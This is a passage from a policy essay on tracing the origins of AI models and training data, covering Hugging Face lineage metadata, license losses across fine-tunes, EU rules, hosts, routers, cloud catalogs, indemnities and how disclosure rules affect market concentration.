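### How much lineage survives on Hugging Face

Most models on Hugging Face come without a complete record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in metadata for all 1,922,385 models there in August 2025, only 29.6 percent listed a base model and 7.1 percent listed a training dataset. In July 2024, Stalnaker found that 37.8 percent of 760,460 models and 27.6 percent of 175,000 datasets declared a license in a form that software could read (*An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*).

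These percentages overstate the problem a little, because some models were trained from scratch and have no parent, and some developers describe their data in a research paper instead of the metadata. But nearly every model learned from some dataset, so these exceptions are unlikely to fully account for the 7.1 percent figure.

The entries that do exist contain many errors. Stalnaker counted 16,477 references to a base model by name alone, without its owner. One such name, "roberta-base", belonged to 39 other models besides the well-known one. In 675 cases, a model was listed as its own parent. He explains that these errors go unnoticed because a model runs even if its page lists the wrong parent, whereas an ordinary program won't install if its list of required components is wrong.

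The free text on a model's page can help identify its parent model when the structured metadata doesn't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 derived models whose structured metadata the benchmark's creators had removed. A simple program listed every model name in the remaining text, and the list included the true parent for 54.3 percent of the models. All of these models originally had a recorded parent, so the program would probably do worse on pages where that field was left blank.

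Researchers sometimes simplify the record further. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most-downloaded parent of each merged model, to avoid counting the model more than once. That is reasonable for statistics, but a buyer who relied on such a dataset would miss at least one of a merged model's parents.

Information also disappears from one generation to the next. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 parents and children and found that the child had a different license in 15 percent of cases. The child's documentation was on average about half as long as the parent's, and roughly 30 percent of derived models had a page whose wording suggests that software wrote it. Stalnaker, who also counted vanished licenses as differences, found a difference in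 24 percent of 274,104 pairs. In nearly a third of those, the parent had a license but the child declared none, and later descendants restored a lost license only 15.9 percent of the time.

Small losses add up over a long chain. Stalnaker's chains contained 6.2 models on average, or about five handoffs. If 15 percent of licenses changed at each handoff, independently of the others, the share that still had the original license at the end would be

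$$0.85^5 \approx 44\%.$$

Many of those changes would be harmless, such as a switch between two permissive licenses.

Tracing probably strengthens hubs, because buyers will look there first and hubs can set the rules for uploading. Hugging Face could refuse uploads with no stated parent, or compare each upload's weights with those of likely parents. Ritch's estimate of about $30 per thousand models suggests it could afford the comparisons. But strict rules might drive hobbyists elsewhere.

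Hugging Face has already enforced the license of a component used to build a model on its site. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts how Hugging Face staff removed the model, which was fine-tuned to sing in the voice of Xi Jinping, and cited the license's ban on political uses. The company could act because it knew which component the model used, but for most uploads it would first have to identify the components.

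### A license duty that disappears at the second company

Moonshot AI added one paragraph to the standard MIT license when it released Kimi K2, an earlier model than the one behind Composer 2. Some companies that use the model, or anything derived from it, in a commercial product must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently on the product's interface. The duty applies if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Suppose the model then passes through two invented companies:

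1. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2 with the license file.
2. A ten-person company fine-tunes it to summarize contracts and uploads the result to a hub. It selects "MIT" from the menu of licenses and doesn't copy the file. It earns $200,000 a month, so it would never have had to display the name.
3. A software company that earns $30 million a month from its product downloads the fine-tuned model and builds it in. Its lawyers see "MIT" and approve it.

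The software company now owes Moonshot a credit that it doesn't know about. The small company caused the breach, but it had the least reason to notice the missing paragraph and has little money to pay for the mistake. If the small company had named Kimi K2 as the parent model, the software company could have looked up the original license. A correct record of a model's lineage is therefore a backup when part of the license gets left out.

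Notices like this rarely reach the final product. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined models whose paperwork was complete and traced 2,104 links from them to applications. The application kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of those links, or 5.75 percent. Most models lack complete notices to begin with. Among 4,077 models labeled with a common permissive license, 3.2 percent included both the license text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 percent of applications. Large companies did no better, with both present in only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organizations.

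The 5.75 percent figure probably overstates how many developers broke a license. The researchers searched for the exact words of the notice, so a credit worded differently counted as missing. Also, many applications contain only an instruction to download the model from the hub. Their developers don't distribute the model themselves, so they can reasonably argue that they owe no notice.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by some of the same researchers, reported a more alarming figure, with 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between models and applications violating the model's license. The rate was 3.2 percent under the European Commission's compatibility table, mostly because the table doesn't cover licenses written specifically for AI models. Google's Gemma license, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to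 include the terms. Applications that replaced an AI-specific license with a permissive one made up 84.9 percent of the violations, and without them the rate falls to about 5 percent.

The higher figure is right only if the application's license was meant to cover the model too. A developer can put its own code under the MIT license and still include the model's terms in a separate file. Most of the conflicts were also easy to fix, since the researchers' software could recommend a compatible license for 86.4 percent of them.

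### The missing papers

In the RxUSA case, small drug wholesalers needed sales histories that only exempt companies higher in the chain could supply. A company that fine-tunes an AI model can end up in a similar position. Suppose a hospital will buy a note-taking tool only if the vendor documents all the data used to train it. The vendor has fine-tuned an open-source model with 20,000 of its own licensed records. It can describe those records in detail, but the original model's developer is exempt from the EU's duty to give downstream companies documentation on the training data. The vendor can't meet the hospital's requirement, and no law helps it get the missing information.

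Four differences make the outcome less severe than it was for the wholesalers. First, EU rules require a company that modifies a model to document only its own changes, and only if they were large, so the fine-tuner doesn't have to supply the missing records. The blocked drug regulation would have made a wholesaler's sale illegal without a full history. With AI models, only the customer insists on a full history, and a customer who learns that nobody can supply one may settle for less.

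The fine-tuner can also prove which model it started from without the developer's help, because an auditor can compare its weights with the open model's. A drug wholesaler, by contrast, couldn't learn a bottle's route by examining the pills. Comparing weights doesn't help trace the training data, however.

The third difference is that a fine-tuner can switch suppliers. A wholesaler that needed papers for a particular drug had to get them from that drug's earlier sellers, but a fine-tuner whose customers care about training data can build on a model whose developer publishes that data, such as OLMo 3 or Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The documented model may perform worse, and changing models takes work, so tracing would burden the fine-tuner but not necessarily put it out of business.

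Finally, an upstream developer that won't disclose its training data loses sales too, because it can't satisfy the hospital whether it sells directly or through a fine-tuner. The authorized drug distributors, by contrast, could refuse to provide a history and still sell to the same pharmacies.

The argument therefore applies best to fine-tuners that lack a good enough documented base model and whose customers demand the full training data, usually because of copyright. Nobody has counted these companies.

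Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 under its newest license, is free to download, but large hosts need a separate agreement with the company. That condition probably disqualifies the license from the EU exemption, as a threshold based on user numbers would. If so, Moonshot would have to give a file on K3's data to companies that build the model into systems for the EU market, and a fine-tuner that does this could complain to the AI Office if it didn't receive the file. A fine-tuner of Kimi K2.5 probably couldn't, because that model's license requires only attribution.

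### Hosts, and what a contract with the developer is worth

A host that runs someone else's model unchanged is the closest AI counterpart to a drug wholesaler. It has better evidence of the model's origin than the wholesaler did of the drug's, because the hash of its file should match the developer's. If the host compresses the model, the hash no longer matches, and the customer has to trust the host or run tests.

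The K3 license gives large hosts another kind of evidence, a signed agreement with Moonshot. Willison (2026) quotes the new clause, which applies to companies that sell access to models and, with their affiliates, earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. They must sign before using K3 commercially. The blocked drug regulation also depended on written agreements with the manufacturer, which most small wholesalers couldn't get. Moonshot's rule instead burdens large hosts, because small ones can operate without a contract, though customers might come to prefer hosts that have one.

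Records of where a model came from and who approved its use could matter a lot in this market because hosts sell nearly the same thing. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through the router OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Hosts that charge the same price can still compete on speed, reliability, or the records they can show customers.

Cursor did not credit Kimi when it launched Composer 2, for example, but Lee Robinson wrote that the company was following the license, as Dataconomy reported. Whether Cursor was complying depended on a private agreement involving Moonshot and Fireworks. Outsiders still can't read that agreement, but a customer worried about Cursor's rights would know which companies to ask.

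Hosts can also use such agreements to remove evidence of a model's origin. Together AI (2026), which announced its own partnership with Moonshot in July, tells customers who fine-tune Kimi models that they have "the flexibility to remove the attribution required in the MIT license." The customer can then legally drop the Kimi name from its interface, but its own users lose the only public sign of the model's origin. Databricks, a data platform that also offers Moonshot's models, forbids its customers to remove or obscure attribution. Someone who sees a product without a Kimi credit can't tell whether its maker broke the license or bought permission.

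A contract also makes a host easier to regulate, and an American host with complete records of its dealings with a Chinese developer would be the easiest to stop. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that a US host could previously download a Chinese model and sell access without ever dealing with its developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit that, because a download could count as a transfer of information. A signed agreement with Moonshot is plainly a transaction. The Commerce Department could try to block it as a security risk, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

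### Routers

A router gives a software company one connection to many models and forwards each request to a host. The router's operator may know more than anyone else about where a particular answer came from, because the software company doesn't always choose the host. *Kimi K2 0905*, a model page on Vercel's AI Gateway, lists Moonshot as the maker and Fireworks as the host.

Routers make a fixed list of components unreliable. Suppose a legal-research product normally uses an American model, but its router sends requests to Kimi when that model is busy. The vendor's AI bill of materials has to list both models, even if Kimi handles only one request in a thousand. If the router then adds a third model, the list is incomplete until the vendor updates it.

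Buyers could respond by banning routers, or by requiring vendors to restrict them to approved models and hosts and to log which model and host answered each request. The log doesn't need to include the text of the question, so a vendor could keep one and still promise not to store customers' data, as Vercel does for this model. A router with both features would help a company that must prove it never used a particular model, as Pentagon contractors had to for Claude.

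### Cloud catalogs as gatekeepers

The large cloud companies let customers buy models from many developers on an existing account. In July 2026 Fireworks began offering Kimi K3 through Microsoft's catalog, Foundry. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles procurement, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks runs the model. A company that already buys from Microsoft may not need to put Fireworks through a separate purchasing process, and for a small supplier that process can be a bigger obstacle than price.

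Microsoft's catalog entry *FW-Kimi-K3* lists Moonshot as the author, Fireworks as the publisher, and Fireworks' computers as the place where the model runs. This covers much of the information the GSA sought through the four roles in its June draft. Without the entry, a customer would have to gather that information from several companies.

Microsoft doesn't vouch for the model, though. The entry calls the Fireworks service a "Non-Microsoft Product", warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems, and leaves customers to decide whether that meets their compliance rules. Databricks describes the Moonshot models it sells as a first-party offering, meaning it supplies them itself. Customers of either company can use a model from the same Chinese developer, but they would turn to different companies if something went wrong.

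A catalog can also spread mistakes. NVIDIA lists K3 under a "Modified MIT License", but Willison points out that the K3 license no longer uses that name. A host that relied on the listing might expect only the old duty to credit Kimi and miss the new requirement to sign an agreement. An error in a popular catalog can mislead more companies than one on a hub, because buyers expect a large company to have checked.

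Cloud companies could become the main enforcers of tracing through their model catalogs, much as Kroger required codes for far more foods than the law did. Microsoft could refuse to list any model without a named parent and a training-data summary, and small developers would have to comply or lose access to its customers. None of these catalog pages sets such a condition, and the cloud companies have a reason not to, since they earn money when customers use the models.

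### Data suppliers

Data suppliers don't have to publish anything under the EU's rules, but developers can't describe their data honestly without information from those suppliers. The existing records are poor. Stalnaker found 34,159 cases in which a model's page named a dataset he couldn't match to any public dataset on the hub. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked 1,015 datasets labeled as permissively licensed and found that 96.5 percent lacked the full license text.

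Bad license terms on data are harder to fix than bad license terms on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues found conflicts in 17.5 percent of 79,667 links between datasets and models. In almost a third of those conflicts, the data was for noncommercial use only and the model had a permissive license. Choosing another license for the model doesn't fix this, so the developer has to get permission from the data's owner or retrain without the data.

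Tracing should help suppliers that can show a license for everything they sell. The EU's summary template already favors them slightly, because a developer can report licensed data in less detail than scraped data. Tracing should hurt suppliers that collected web pages without permission, because they can prove that they sold the collection but not that they had the right to sell it.

### Has anyone lost business over origin?

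The clearest cases involve governments. The Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems, including copies that contractors had supplied, and the GSA's clause restricts foreign models in new contracts. Neither targeted intermediaries for keeping bad records, and a contractor with a complete list of its models would still have lost Claude.

Private cases are rarer. Cursor told Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, but its customers hadn't forced it to. Hugging Face blocked a fine-tuner when it removed the singing model, but because of how people used the model, not because documents were missing. Suppliers have also acted against distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation with Claude, which can be used to extract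 the model's reasoning. This restriction makes copying harder for everyone, not just intermediaries.

Zhou also notes that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies, over distillation. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the administration could get American companies to drop Chinese models without a formal ban, and quoted an unnamed source who called the process "slower and more durable." If that is right, some hosts and fine-tuners will lose customers quietly, and it will be hard to tell whether those customers left because of the administration's efforts or because of price or quality.

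Nearly 200 American startups have argued that broad restrictions on Chinese models would raise their costs and strengthen the large sellers of proprietary models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. They have an obvious interest in cheap models, and they were objecting to limits on access, which would hurt them even if they kept perfect records. Tracing would matter to them mainly as a way to enforce those limits. A startup that had built on Kimi would have to disclose it, and one that didn't know which model it had built on might have to stop selling until it found out.

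## Do demands for tracing favor companies that do everything in-house?

Demands for tracing probably do favor companies that do everything in-house, but by less than the theory suggests. An integrated provider has fewer outside companies to ask for records and can spread the cost of paperwork over more sales. EU rules are also easier on a developer that retrains its own model than on an outsider doing the same work. And a large seller can offer to pay for legal claims against a customer without explaining what data it used.

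Nobody has measured how tracing affects the market shares of AI companies, and AI was already concentrated before the tracing rules applied. The best measurements come from a different rule, the EU's privacy law. When it took effect in 2018, websites dropped many suppliers but tended to keep Google and Facebook, and most of that shift had disappeared by the end of the year.

### Records that get lost between companies

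Suppose that 90 percent of the time a model or dataset passes from one company to another, complete records go with it. If the handovers are independent, the chance that the records are still complete after $n$ of them is $0.9^n$, or 73 percent for three handovers and 53 percent for six. A fully integrated provider has no handovers between companies, so in theory its records are complete.

Companies that do everything in-house lose records too. Teams keep files in different systems, and the one person who knew where a dataset came from may leave the company. If each internal handover keeps the records 97 percent of the time, the chance of a complete record after three handovers is 91 percent. That is much better than the 73 percent for separate companies, but they could match it with good contracts and careful staff.

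Those rates are invented, and the missing base-model entries on Hugging Face suggest that many real handovers go worse. When records are that poor, an integrated provider has a big advantage, but a fine-tuner can also stand out just by naming its parent model.

Buying a company to bring its work in-house doesn't recover records that the company never had. SpaceX now owns Cursor, but it did not learn through the purchase what data Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. The group can have complete records only for models it trains from the start.

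Even the largest developers buy some of their inputs. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) compiles public reports of business ties between AI companies. Its dataset records Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta all using Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to prepare or label training data. Each therefore had at least one handover to document.

### Who can afford the paperwork

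Some compliance costs are about the same however much a company sells. If documentation and legal review cost $200,000 a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $100 million and 10 percent for one with sales of $2 million. If the smaller company's profit margin was 10 percent before these costs, they would use up all of its profit.

The cost isn't completely fixed, because a large company usually has more models and datasets to document. But even if the large company paid ten times as much as the small one, it would spend only 2 percent of its revenue. The small company could narrow the gap by buying a standard tool. At $20,000 a year, that would cost 1 percent of its revenue, if someone sells a tool that does the job. The small drug wholesaler that wrote to FDA found a cheap product only on its second attempt, and even that one didn't cover everything.

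Buyers have fixed costs as well. Suppose a bank spends $15,000 checking each new AI supplier. It won't do that for a $10,000 contract, however good the supplier's records are. If it needs five tools, buying them all from one supplier cuts the cost of checks from $75,000 to $15,000. This favors companies with many products, so a cloud provider that sells other companies' models can benefit as much as a developer that trains its own.

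Lawmakers can reduce these costs with exemptions. US rules on tracing food and drugs exempt the smallest businesses or give them more time, and the EU's AI Act imposes no requirements on a fine-tuner unless its changes are large. California's AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies, but a fine-tuner with two datasets could probably write the required summary in a few days. The $200,000 figure is therefore more realistic for customers' demands than for current law. A hospital or bank can require far more than the statutes do, and it doesn't have to exempt small suppliers.

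### Retraining your own model

The EU's one-third rule applies to outsiders who modify a model but not to a developer that retrains its own. The European Commission's earlier working paper was more even-handed because, as Orrick notes, it would have allowed a developer's own modifications to count as a new model too. The final guidelines removed that possibility.

Suppose a base model's developer and an outsider each train the model further, using half as much compute as its original training. The developer updates its existing documents, while the outsider has to write its own set.

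Ownership could determine whether Cursor counts as a provider. If it builds another model on Kimi with as much training compute as it used for Composer 2, it will probably be the provider. If it further trains a Grok model on behalf of SpaceXAI, which belongs to the same group, the Commission would probably treat the work as part of the original model's lifecycle.

The lighter treatment saves the developer some repeated paperwork, but the developer still has to document both the base model and everything it adds, while the outsider documents only its additions. A company deciding whether to build a base model or adapt one therefore faces less paperwork under EU law if it adapts.

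Orrick also expects developers to consider new license terms for companies that modify their models, such as a duty to report performance information. These terms would let a developer learn how well its customers' versions work, which is useful if it sells competing products.

### Paying claims instead of disclosing data

A buyer worried only about copyright may not care what data a model was trained on if the seller's indemnity covers any lawsuit. Suppose the buyer faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $5 million claim, an expected cost of $50,000 a year. An indemnity from a company with billions in cash removes nearly all of that cost. The same indemnity from a company with $2 million in revenue is worth far less, because one claim would bankrupt the company.

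The largest sellers introduced such promises in 2023. The table gives the terms they announced that year, which they may have changed since.

| Company | What it offered to cover in 2023 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Content that business customers made with certain features of Firefly, its image generator | Only the features and contracts that Adobe designated |
| Microsoft | Copyright claims over the output of its paid Copilot assistants | Customers had to use the built-in filters and not try to infringe |
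| Google Cloud | Claims over its training data, and over the output of listed services | No cover for output that a customer made in order to infringe |
| Amazon | Copyright claims over the output of its own Titan models and some other services | The first list didn't include other developers' models in Amazon's catalog |
| OpenAI | Copyright claims against business customers and developers who use its models | No cover for output that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products |

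OpenAI's exclusions also applied if the customer switched off safety features, had no right to the files it used for fine-tuning, or faced a trademark claim. These limits matter most to intermediaries. A small company that fine-tunes an OpenAI model and builds it into a legal-research product does several things that can void the indemnity. If its own customers ask for an indemnity, it may have to offer one that no one else backs. A customer who buys directly from OpenAI and uses the output unchanged keeps the indemnity.

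Cen, Hopkins and colleagues warned in the 2023 essay *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* that powerful base-model developers could use non-negotiable terms to push liability onto the companies that build on their models. The indemnities show that large sellers will also accept liability when customers care enough, but they use the exclusions to pass back much of the risk that comes from building something new with the model.

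Indemnities may have cost the sellers little so far, because rightsholders have mostly sued developers rather than their customers. In January 2026, for example, music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic, alleging that it had illegally downloaded more than 20,000 songs. A court ruling that a popular model contains infringing copies, as the Munich court held for OpenAI, could change that. Many customers might then claim at once, so a large seller can't count on spreading the risk the way a car insurer does.

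An indemnity also covers only the risks that money can fix. It wouldn't make a poisoned model safe, and a promise to pay copyright damages wouldn't have let a contractor keep Claude in a Pentagon system. Buyers who ask about origin or security still need tracing records.

### Models trained on licensed data

Companies that own large content libraries can train on material they already have rights to. Adobe said it had trained the first Firefly model on its stock-photo library, openly licensed work and images whose copyright had expired. In September 2023, Getty Images and Nvidia launched an image generator trained only on Getty's own stock-photo library. Both companies already had contracts with the people who supplied their libraries, while a rival without a library would have to negotiate for one.

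Firefly also shows that a supplier's record can be correct but incomplete. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of Firefly's training images had come from AI generators, including the rival service Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library, and Adobe had a license from each contributor, so a provenance record that listed only licenses would have been correct. But some customers chose Firefly to avoid models trained on scraped pictures, and that record would not have shown them that part of Firefly's training data came from such a model.

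Owning the library didn't prevent this, because thousands of outside contributors supply it. Adobe would have had to ask each of them how they made their pictures, just as a fine-tuner has to ask its suppliers how they made their data.

### What a privacy law did to website suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies handle personal data. Websites share visitors' data with outside suppliers that place advertisements, measure traffic or host videos, so the law made each supplier a legal risk for the site. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) measured how websites responded. The researchers used software that posed as a user in France to visit more than 27,000 popular websites and record which suppliers each site contacted. The visits began just before GDPR enforcement started on May 25, 2018, and continued through the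 end of the year.

A week after that date, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2,$$

where $s_j$ is supplier $j$'s share in percent. Ten suppliers with 10 percent each give an HHI of 1,000. If two of them had 30 percent each and the other eight had 5 percent, it would be 2,000. If every supplier lost the same fraction of its customers, the index wouldn't change, so a rise means that the small suppliers lost more.

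The HHI for all website suppliers rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171, and for advertising suppliers it rose 25 percent. Some sites had used two competing suppliers and dropped one. When one of two advertising suppliers was Google's ad platform, sites kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. In the same situation, they kept Google Analytics 93.5 percent of the time among traffic-measurement tools and Facebook 87.2 percent of the time among social media suppliers. But they kept Taboola only 21.7 percent of the time, even though it was the largest supplier of ads that look like articles.

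The law required sites that asked for consent to name every outside company that would receive the visitor's data, which is a small tracing rule. The researchers found that the rise in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked for consent, so a preference for showing visitors a short list of familiar names probably does not explain it. The sites themselves were choosing the large suppliers, perhaps because they trusted them to comply or because those suppliers had better products.

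By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers per site and the overall HHI had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, the category that regulators had scrutinized most, sites still used 6.3 percent fewer suppliers than before, and the category was still 6.3 percent more concentrated.

The rebound has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for AI. Site owners may have panicked at the deadline and then found that the small suppliers could comply. Or they may have noticed that regulators weren't punishing anyone, since the industry's first fines came at the end of 2020. If the second explanation is right, strict enforcement would have made the shift last longer.

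The study has no clean control group, because sites outside Europe also changed their behavior. The researchers therefore compared each site with itself before the deadline and trusted the first-week figures more than the December ones. Use of suppliers had been growing by about 6 percent a year. If that growth would have continued without the law, the average site would have had about 15 suppliers by December, so part of the drop may have persisted without showing in the December figures.

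Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because regulators can base fines on worldwide revenue, as they can under the AI Act. A company with €1 billion in worldwide sales and €20 million in Europe could face a fine of €30 million, more than its annual sales there. Such a company has a strong reason to drop a supplier it can't vouch for, or to leave the European market.

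### A rule that burdened the integrated vendors

The United States is about to drop a disclosure rule for some medical AI. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supply with it. These include who built the tool, who funded it, what data it learned from and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change. In October 2026 the health department's technology office, ONC, issued a final rule that ends the requirement on December 28.

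The duty fell on the integrated companies. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it applied to tools that a vendor supplied as part of its certified software. A startup that sold a sepsis alert directly to a hospital did not have to provide the 31 facts. Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH supply most of the health-record systems in US hospitals and clinics, so the rule covered the largest companies in the market but not smaller rivals like that startup. The proposal to end the rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), quotes the certified vendors' trade association calling this "simply unacceptable". ONC replied that its legal authority didn't let it treat similar products alike.

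These vendors' complaints suggest that tracing doesn't always help integrated companies. Who has to comply seems to matter more than the disclosure itself. The blocked US drug regulation burdened small wholesalers, while the health rule burdened the dominant platforms.

ONC justified the removal partly by saying it had no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened the information. This is weak support for the removal, because hospitals don't normally publish which screens their staff look at. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some argued the information was meant for the hospital committees that choose and monitor the tools. The office was also carrying out presidential orders to cut regulation, so its decision isn't a neutral judgment of whether the rule worked.

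ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) predicts that fewer requirements will make it easier for new companies to enter the market and give hospitals more choice. The rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to show how they manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both the forecast and the estimated $1.55 billion in savings cover the whole rule.

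Hospitals that still want the 31 facts will have to demand them in their purchase contracts. A hospital can negotiate once for ten tools from its health-record vendor, but has to negotiate ten times if it buys them from ten startups. The certified vendors could benefit twice, since they lose a legal duty and are easier for a hospital to question. A small hospital may not get answers, though, because it has little leverage over a company that runs all its patient records.

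### AI was concentrated before tracing

To map the AI industry, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started with 36 model developers and searched for news about them in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and extracted the relationships they described, such as investments and supply deals. The researchers checked 50 of these relationships at random and confirmed 45. Of the other five, four came from sources they couldn't check and one had the wrong status.

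| Part of the industry | Companies | Ties held by the most connected 10 percent | Number of equal companies that would give the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

Tracing rules cover data more than any other input, and data is the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain, measured by the share of ties that the top companies hold. Computing hardware is the most concentrated, which is consistent with a few companies dominating the industry because chips and training runs are expensive.

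These figures count relationships. Part of the concentration comes from the method, because a search that starts from 36 developers will find more ties for those 36 than for anyone else. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that a measure based on revenue would probably show more concentration.

Sales estimates suggest that they are right. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic had 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those three shares alone give an HHI of

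$$40^2 + 27^2 + 21^2 = 2{,}770,$$

which is above the 2,500 points at which US merger guidelines from 2010 called a market highly concentrated. On the same scale, the models row in the table comes to about 360. Menlo's estimate is a year old and comes from an interested party, but the three shares would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

The map also shows that the share of ties held by the most connected tenth of companies began rising at the end of 2023, well before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. But the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same HHI also rose, which points to lower concentration, so the overall trend is ambiguous. Both measures can rise when many small companies enter with one or two ties each. Nothing in the figures suggests that companies in the middle were disappearing.

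Computing costs explain the pattern better than tracing does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Spending $200,000 on records would add less than 0.2 percent to that, too little to decide who builds base models. For a company that spends $50,000 fine-tuning a model, the same records would cost four times as much as the training. Any effect of tracing on concentration should therefore show up among companies that adapt models.

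Integration can also raise profits when nobody asks for records. Suppose that at a price of $p$ dollars a month, a product sells to $100 - p$ thousand customers, and serving each one costs $20 a month. A single company that makes both the model and the product earns the most by charging $60 and serving 40,000 customers. If the company is split into a model developer and a product company, each with no competitors, the developer's best price to the product company is $60. The product company then charges customers $80 instead of $60 and sells to only 20,000 of them. Joint profit falls from $1.6 million to $1.2 million a month.

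The 2023 essay by Cen and colleagues mentions this problem, which economists call double marginalization, and notes that competition among the product companies removes it. It also warns that developers may enter their customers' most profitable markets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supplied Cursor with models while selling their own coding tools. Purchases and product launches like these would make sense without tracing rules, so a rise in integration doesn't by itself show that the rules caused it.

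### Integrated companies that don't disclose

An integrated provider can benefit from its records only if it is willing to show them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates how much developers publish about their models. In December 2025 the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data and compute were among the topics developers were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. All three train their own models and sell products built on them, so controlling the whole process doesn't determine how much a company reveals.

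A buyer that insists on full training-data records would therefore reject most of the leading integrated providers along with the fine-tuners. If the buyer asks only for the base model's name and license, a fine-tuner can usually comply. Integrated providers gain most from demands between these two, such as a signed statement that the seller knows what data its model was trained on and takes responsibility for it.

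Companies that depend on others' models are also doing well so far. In the map's list of the most connected suppliers, Hugging Face has 140 ties and Together AI, which mostly hosts other developers' open models, has 78. DeepSeek, which gives away its models' weights, has 67. Menlo estimates that open models' share of spending fell from 19 to 11 percent in a year. But a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers pays nobody for access, so these estimates leave out much of the use.

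Buying into a supplier can also drive away its other customers. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI for nearly half the company. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using it because Scale's work could show Meta what Google was building. Other data suppliers stood to pick up the business. A developer that ties its suppliers more closely to itself gives its competitors more reason to buy from independent ones.

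## Who certifies origins, and can buyers rely on the certificate?

Few outside bodies certify where an AI model or its training data came from. The best-known AI certificates cover a company's procedures or how safely its product behaves. One label, from the nonprofit Fairly Trained, covers the rights to training data, but only 13 companies were on its public list in December 2025. Buyers have reason for caution, because auditors in other industries have often passed companies that should have failed when those companies chose and paid them. In an experiment in India, the same auditors reported more honestly when someone other than the audited company assigned them, paid them and rechecked their work.

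### Why one check can replace many

Suppose 50 suppliers sell to 200 buyers, and every buyer checks every supplier. That takes 50 × 200 = 10,000 checks. If a certifier checks each supplier once and all the buyers accept the result, it takes 50. With $N$ suppliers, $M$ buyers, a cost of $c$ for each buyer's check and a cost of $C$ for each certificate, certification is cheaper when

$$N C < N M c, \quad \text{or} \quad C < M c.$$

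If a buyer's check costs $15,000, as in the earlier example of a bank, a certificate that replaces 200 checks saves money at any price below $3 million. Real savings are smaller because few suppliers sell to every buyer. If only ten buyers would check a supplier, the certificate breaks even at $150,000. Each buyer also still has to read the certificate to see whether it covers the product it is buying.

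A certifier can also see records that a supplier would never show its customers. A developer that keeps its training data secret might let an auditor read its licenses and logs on site under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor would tell buyers only whether the developer had a license for all the data. Such audits matter more for data than for model lineage, because outsiders can sometimes identify a model's parent by testing but can rarely work out what data trained it.

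However, buyers who rely on the same certifier share its mistakes. Suppose a buyer's own check misses a false record 30 percent of the time and a certifier's check misses it 5 percent of the time. Each buyer is safer with the certificate, but the chance that five buyers all miss the record rises from about 0.2 percent ($0.3^5$) if they check independently to 5 percent if they all rely on the certifier.

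The count of 50 also holds only if each certificate covers what the supplier bought from others. To certify all the data behind Composer 2, a certifier would need Cursor's cooperation and either Moonshot's cooperation or a certificate from someone Moonshot had cooperated with.

### What the existing certificates cover

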